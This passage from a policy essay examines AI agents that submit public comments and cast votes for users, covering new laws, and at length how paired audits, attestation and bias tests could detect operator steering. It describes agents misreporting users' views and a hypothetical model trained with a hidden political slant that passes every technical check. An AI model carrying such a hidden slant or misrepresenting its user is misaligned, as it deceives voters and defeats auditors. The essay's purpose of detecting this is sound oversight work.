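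Online signing would weaken this protection. Arizona already lets voters sign candidates' nomination petitions on a state website by entering personal details, which the state checks against its records. An agent with those details could probably sign for a voter. This would break the ban on proxies, but the state might be unable to detect it. Britain's parliamentary petitions carry less risk because they are only requests. The government responds to those with 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers debating those with 100,000.

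### New rules for comments

California has gone furthest in regulating AI comments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159, a bill by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, on 30 September 2026, after both houses had passed it with no votes against. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), provides that AI systems are not "persons" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.

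The change to the word "person" may achieve little. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, points out that no agency was treating AI systems as people. The ban on false representation is more useful because it covers forgery, but its section sets no penalty, and it covers only forgery done with AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the law would not have applied to the campaign that Cabaldon gave as a main reason for it.

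Steering probably falls outside the ban too. Ruth did contact the air district, through an agent she had authorised, even if it misreported her views. The law lets people use AI to take part as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". That limit would stop one person's agent from sending 5,000 letters, but an operator steering the agents of a million users would need only one letter from each. The law doesn't change the state's Elections Code, so the existing rules for petitions still apply.

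California agencies may also use tools that check whether AI was involved. According to the committee's analysis, the tools required by an earlier state law detect AI-made images, audio and video. These tools would help detect a fake speaker at an online hearing but not an AI-written comment.

Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana proposed H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which was on the agenda of a House committee meeting on 22 July 2026. The bill would require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each online comment. Agencies would label mass comments and could publish a single sample with the number of similar comments received. The government's auditors would report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are.

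The reporting requirement is a good idea, since nobody has reliable figures. The test of who submitted a comment is less sensible, because a letter that Ruth wrote herself could fail if her agent filled in the form, while one written entirely by an AI would pass if she submitted it herself. The bill would also do nothing to limit the influence of mass comments, because it leaves agencies free to consider them as they do now.

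The Administrative Conference's non-binding 2021 recommendations already cover many of the same points. They suggest that agencies group duplicates, flag comments they know to be computer-generated, and let people ask for the removal of comments falsely made in their names, even after the deadline. The Conference declined to say whether the number of comments should count. Marcum and Paine report that it asked for public views on how agencies process comments on 26 October 2026, so it had only begun to gather evidence by the end of the year.

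### The cost to people who need help

Every check also turns away some honest people. If the South Coast district had counted only the emails whose senders replied to its check, it would have kept fewer than 600 of the 20,000, even if all 20,000 had been genuine. More people would probably respond if asked immediately, but those who are busy, wary of scams or bad with computers would still drop out.

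AI can help some of the same people take part when they otherwise couldn't. The Assembly committee noted that it may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. The committee also described Objector, a British service that reads planning applications and drafts objections to them. A couple built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours fighting plans for a building near their home. Companies have long paid lawyers to do this work, so such tools could narrow the gap between companies and residents. The tools also give officials much more to read, and some of the objections will be poor.

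The groups that opposed SB 1159, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, worried about how officials would decide that a comment came from a machine. Oakland Privacy noted that Californians have the right to comment at local meetings under an alias, which identity checks would take away. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could dismiss an unwelcome request by declaring the requester an AI. The danger is real because detection programs make mistakes and a critic would struggle to prove that she wrote her own letter.

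Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information chose a milder restriction in 2026. Staff were receiving long AI-written appeals with errors and irrelevant references, so the office now accepts appeals only through its website or by post, not by email. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that one employee worried about accessibility and another pointed out that people could still paste AI text into the web form. Each appeal also costs €50, which would make filing many of them expensive but may put off people with little money.

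Strict checks make more sense for petitions than for comments. Every forged signature adds to the total, and a state can make exceptions for people who cannot sign normally. California lets a disabled voter make a mark in front of a witness while someone else fills in her name and address. A sound argument about a proposed rule is useful to an agency no matter who wrote it, so a CAPTCHA that blocks it does more harm than good. The commenter's identity matters when the comment relies on it, as when someone writes that her son's asthma gets worse on smoggy days.

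For other comments, agencies could stop publishing totals they have not checked, and send each person named on a comment a copy with an easy way to withdraw it. A mailed copy would reach Ruth even if her agent ran her inbox, but she would still have to read it closely enough to see that the rebate was missing.

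## Testing whether agents vote as their users would

If Ruth finds that her agent has dropped a rebate from her letter or voted against a bond measure she supports, she cannot tell from one case whether somebody steered it, because agents also make mistakes when nobody steers them. Steering would appear as mistakes that favor one side across many users, so testers first need to know how often agents get their users' votes wrong without it.

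### How accurate agents are now

The Stanford students whose agents traded votes in class had already tested how often those agents would vote as they did. About thirty students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing what their answers were for. They then discussed their views with Claude, and software put the resulting notes into each agent's system prompt. According to Free Systems, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

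Coin tosses may be too easy a comparison. If 70% of the students' votes went to the more popular side of each proposal, an agent that always picked that side would have scored 70% without any information about its user.

Two agents got all ten votes right, which would rarely happen by luck. One belonged to a student who noticed, after about twenty questions, that Claude kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she told it to ask ten questions it expected her to find hard. The other student told Claude to argue with his answers. Both methods seem sensible, but one small test cannot show that they caused the high scores.

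The class also found that people were often unsure what they thought, and sometimes felt that Claude was thinking for them. This complicates any test of an agent's accuracy, because a user's own vote is an unreliable standard if she might vote differently next week.

Agents that act on stored notes may express the model's own ideas instead of the user's. *Habermolt* compares opinions that agents wrote from stored notes with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions within the same debate had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents worked from notes and 0.649 after an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents working from notes began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. However, only 33 of the opinions followed an interview, and users who completed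 one may already have had more unusual views.

Only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents ever revised an opinion, even though a weekly email pointed them to something their agent might have got wrong. Low and Duys, who built the platform, warn in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that an agent nobody corrects ends up reflecting the company that built its model. A provider therefore cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its agents are accurate.

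Errors can also favor one side without anyone intending it. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Meta's Llama, predict how 10,912 Americans voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They gave the models only each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. Both models predicted about 85% of the 2020 votes correctly. Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was off by only 3 points, but its estimate was almost 11 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women.

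The obvious remedies did not work. Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer changed almost nothing, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made some errors worse. For 2020, its estimate of the Democratic share among Native Americans went from 12 points too high to 26 points too high, though only 89 were in the sample.

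Telling Claude less about the voter sometimes reduced its errors. When Qi and colleagues left out gender, the largest error for either gender fell by 42%, and when they left out education, the largest error for any education group fell by 64%. But leaving out race raised the average error across racial groups by about 40%, so an operator would have to test each piece of information separately. An agent that had interviewed its user would know far more than these six facts, so its errors should be smaller, but it would still have to guess on subjects the interview didn't cover.

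When agents negotiate instead of just voting, an agent can state its user's view correctly and still get her a poor result. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents for invented people discuss how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. They measured how close the group's budget came to what each person wanted. Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the four other models, and Mistral's had the least.

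In a separate experiment, 746 real people tried joining a discussion themselves (average rating 7.6 out of 10), sending an agent (6.9), and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone (6.1). They generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but this part of the study did not measure how much influence each agent had. An operator could weaken one side by making its users' agents briefer and more agreeable, and those users might still be satisfied. When agents bargain, testers should therefore also measure how closely the outcome matches each user's wishes.

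### A paired audit

An auditor can separate steering from ordinary error by comparing each agent's vote with the vote its user casts by hand. The auditor draws users at random from everyone who has authorised the agent, rather than relying on volunteers, who probably check their agents more than other people do. The developer must not learn who is in the sample, or it could make only those users' agents vote as their users would.

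Suppose the draw includes Ruth. The auditor sends her the ballot and the official guide, and she marks her choices herself before seeing her agent's picks, since those might sway her. The auditor then records how the agent votes on the same ballot through the ordinary service, with its usual memory and system prompt. A practice ballot would keep her real vote secret and leave time to fix any problem before the election.

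For each measure, the auditor counts the disagreements in each direction. Let $b$ be the number of users who voted No while their agents voted Yes, and $c$ the number who voted Yes while their agents voted No. If a disagreement is equally likely to go either way, the quantity

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. A value outside that range is evidence of a lean.

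When most users are on one side, this test can make random errors look like manipulation. If 80% of users support a measure and every agent has the same 10% chance of error, 8% of all users will have a Yes turned into a No and only 2% the reverse. The errors shift the vote against the measure even though nobody biased the agents. The auditor should therefore also compare the error rate among Yes voters with the rate among No voters. In a close contest, the two methods give much the same answer.

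The size of the sample depends on how often agents disagree with their users and how small a lean the auditor wants to find. Let $D$ be the share of users whose agents disagree with them, and $\delta$ the net lean, meaning the share of users whose votes move one way minus the share whose votes move the other way. For an 80% chance of detecting the lean at the 5% level, the auditor needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(D-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

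users. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Suppose agents disagree with 10% of users, 6% in one direction and 4% in the other, so the net lean is 2 points. The formula gives about 1,950 users. The auditor would expect around 195 disagreements, split roughly 117 to 78. A split of 112 to 83 would be just wide enough to count as evidence.

Less accurate agents make steering harder to detect. If agents disagreed with their users 38% of the time, as in the Stanford class, the auditor would need about 7,440 users to find the same 2-point lean. A developer that wanted to hide steering would have a reason to leave its agents inaccurate.

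Small biases in how agents vote are the bigger difficulty. In the earlier example, people delegate a fifth of all votes and one provider handles 40% of these, so in an election with a million voters, that provider casts 80,000 votes.

| Net lean | Users needed for an 80% chance of detection | Movement of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,200 votes |
| 1 point | 7,830 | 1,600 votes |
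| 0.5 points | 31,350 | 800 votes |
| 0.1 points | 784,000 | 160 votes |

A half-point lean would decide a race that the favoured candidate won by 700 votes, but an audit of 1,950 users would have only about an 11% chance of detecting it. To reliably detect a lean of a tenth of a point, the auditor would need almost ten times as many users as the provider has.

Auditors can find smaller leans by combining contests. If an agent favours one party on all 20 items of a ballot, 1,950 users provide 39,000 comparisons, although one person's answers are not fully independent of each other. Combining contests would not help against a developer that interfered in a single close race. If auditors tested the 20 items separately and the tests were independent, there would be about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even with honest agents. Auditors should set a stricter threshold for each item or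 repeat any test that fails.

Testers should also look at groups of users separately, because errors that favour one party among men and another among women can nearly cancel out in the total, as Claude's did. The most important comparison is probably between users who told the agent their view on a measure and users who did not, since a developer can most safely steer the votes of people who have said nothing.

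The audit can show that votes are clearly going wrong in one direction, but not why. The lean could come from a slanted system prompt, the training data or the way the agent interviewed people. Only the company's records are likely to show whether somebody intended it.

### What technical checks prove

The operator could change the agent between the audit and the election. Several technical checks can help show that the agent casting the votes is the one the auditors tested.

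The simplest check is for companies to publish their system prompts. Anthropic does this for Claude.ai, and xAI began doing so after the unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt. Readers can spot an obviously slanted instruction, but they have to trust that the company is using the published text. The published prompt may also cover only the company's own chatbot. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) points out that businesses that reach Claude through its programming interface may set it up to reflect their own values. A union's ballot helper built on Claude could therefore have a very different prompt from Claude.ai's.

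An operator can also freeze the agent's model, instructions and settings until the vote is over. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) shows why a test of one version may not apply to a later one. When asked about abortion, Grok 3 adjusted its answers towards the views of both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Freezing the agent would prevent such a change, but the web pages it reads could still change.

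When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone can download the model and test it as often as they like, which makes large audits much cheaper. But auditors can't tell from the weights alone how the model will vote, and publishing them doesn't prove that the operator is running the same model.

Attestation can prove that an operator is running the same version of an agent that auditors tested. When the operator starts the agent on suitable hardware, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the tested version. Changing even one number in the model changes the fingerprint. The fingerprint must also cover the system prompt and search settings, or the operator could change those without being detected. The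 proof depends on the chip being secure and its manufacturer honest.

Finally, an auditor can rerun a vote by giving an independent copy of the agent the same ballot, user profile and sources. If the copy votes differently, somebody may have altered the vote or given the original agent different inputs. A model's answers to the same question can also vary by chance, so the auditor needs to know how often they do. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, Claude's answers varied for fewer than 1% of voters, so many mismatches would be suspicious. Llama's varied for 10 to 16%, which would make tampering harder to spot.

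None of these checks proves that the agent is loyal to its user. Suppose a developer trains a model to vote against rent control whenever the user has not mentioned rent. The developer publishes the model and a harmless system prompt, freezes both, runs them on attested hardware and invites everyone to rerun the votes. The fingerprint matches and every rerun gives the same result, because the published model has the same slant. A paired audit could reveal the slant if enough of the sampled users supported rent control but had not mentioned rent to the agent. But a model may still have hidden behaviour that no test reveals.

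The checks are most useful when combined with a paired audit. If auditors have compared an agent with 1,950 of its users, they can use attestation to confirm that the same agent cast the real votes. This prevents the operator from passing the audit with an honest agent and then replacing it before the election.

### What companies and researchers measure now

AI companies mostly test whether their models discuss politics fairly. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policies and another to argue for Republican ones. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused either request.

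On the main measure, even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The original test covered mainly American topics and only one answer at a time, so it would not show a slant that built up during a conversation.

A Claude model graded other Claude models, which is awkward, but the results did not depend heavily on the grader. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's grades on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85% of the time. AI graders can still miss things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases in which GPT-5 passed a pair of answers even though one of them, while polite and neutral, did not do what the user asked.

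People may also judge slant differently from AI graders. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Hall and two colleagues in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and more trusted.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with each topic worded in ways that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. OpenAI's October 2026 update on election safeguards still referred to this test and gave no newer score.

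OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred does, as many as 1% of political answers could show signs of bias. The test also left out web search, which an agent would probably use to research candidates for judge.

Timoneda's audit examines whether a model treats users differently according to their politics, which these tests largely miss. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems on five topics, scripted users revealed their views and then asked a direct question. Two AI graders scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

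GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to other users. An average score across all users can hide such differences, because a model that always gives a balanced answer and one that gives each side the answer it prefers could both average 5.

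### Whether balanced answers mean faithful votes

A chatbot can be perfectly even-handed and still be a bad voting agent. Suppose Ruth supports a gun control measure and her brother-in-law opposes it. An even-handed chatbot gives both the same fair summary of the arguments, but a faithful agent has to vote Yes for Ruth and No for him. An agent that wrote the fair summary and then voted No for both could get a perfect score on Anthropic's test.

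The evidence so far suggests that giving balanced answers and choosing for a user who has stated no view are separate abilities. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%, but their successors usually favoured opposite parties when Convovo made them choose for unknown voters. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different versions of the models. Still, a company could not use a high score for balanced answers to show what its agent does for such users.

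GPT-5.5 moved towards each user's opinion on abortion, which is a fault in a chatbot giving information but roughly what a delegate should do. However, strong liberals got answers clearly on their side, while strong conservatives got answers near the middle on average. If the model voted as it spoke, only liberal users could rely on it to vote as they would.

Tests of balance are still useful for agents that only give advice, since a user like Ruth needs a fair account of a measure before she decides. They also cost much less than a paired audit because they need no real voters. But a company that wants to show that its agents vote faithfully has to compare the agents' votes with their users' votes.

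### Outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI now give outsiders unusually close access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

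Earlier outside testing focused on other dangers. The outside assessments OpenAI listed for GPT-5 covered whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks, but not how it handled politics. In April 2026, however, Anthropic was working with three outside groups on a broader review of how Claude handles free expression, including political conversations.

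In an audit of voting agents, assessors with an employee's access could see changes to the system prompt, look for political goals in the training instructions and confirm which version was running. They might also find the cause of a slant, which a comparison of votes cannot reveal. But redactions and delays would seriously weaken such an audit. OpenAI could ask an assessor to delay a report for a month for ordinary business reasons, and the election might take place during that month.

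### Who should run the audits

A developer should test its own agents, because it can do so cheaply and fix problems early. But it should not be the final judge of whether they pass, since a developer that was steering votes would be unlikely to publish the evidence. The government in power should not be the final judge either, because it could misuse audits just as it could misuse enforcement of a duty of loyalty. Fortune (2025) described AI companies already having to adapt to new federal purchasing rules and to a political climate in which complaints of bias can be a serious business risk.

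An independent body would be safer, funded by a fee on all providers. Its overseers should include representatives of rival parties, which already watch one another when officials count paper ballots. The body should publish its sample size, questions and failure threshold before it collects any votes, so that nobody can adjust the rules to suit the result. It would need a legal right to draw users from the provider's full list without revealing their names to the staff who run the agents.

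Universities and newspapers could run smaller audits without the company's permission. The Algorithms+Elections Project recruited ordinary ChatGPT users for its study, and a survey company could find a couple of thousand people who use a popular voting agent. The provider would have little chance of identifying these people, though they would not be a perfect random sample. Regular audits like these would also guard against an official auditor that had grown too close to the companies.

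### What should follow a failed audit

An honest agent will sometimes fail the test by chance, so the auditor should first repeat it with new users. If the lean appears again before the election, the operator should stop its agents voting on the affected items and hand those decisions back to the users. It should also tell each user which votes are in question and which way the errors lean. The operator would have to do this even if no one intended the lean. Fines and prosecutions should depend on what investigators find in the company's records.

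A lean that appears only after voting has begun is harder to deal with. Auditors should also test for it while voting is open, because people may remember their wishes differently once they know who won. Suppose such a test of 1,950 users finds a 2-point lean towards the winner among the provider's 80,000 votes. The margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the true lean is probably between 0.6 and 3.4 points, which means the agents added between 960 and 5,440 votes to the winner's margin.

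If the winner led by 10,000 votes, the result can stand. If the lead was 500, even the lowest estimate is enough to have changed the result, and a court would have good reason to order a new election. With a lead of 3,000, nobody could tell from this audit who should have won. To find out, the auditor would have to test several thousand more users, and could do so reliably only if it had collected their hand-cast votes before the count.
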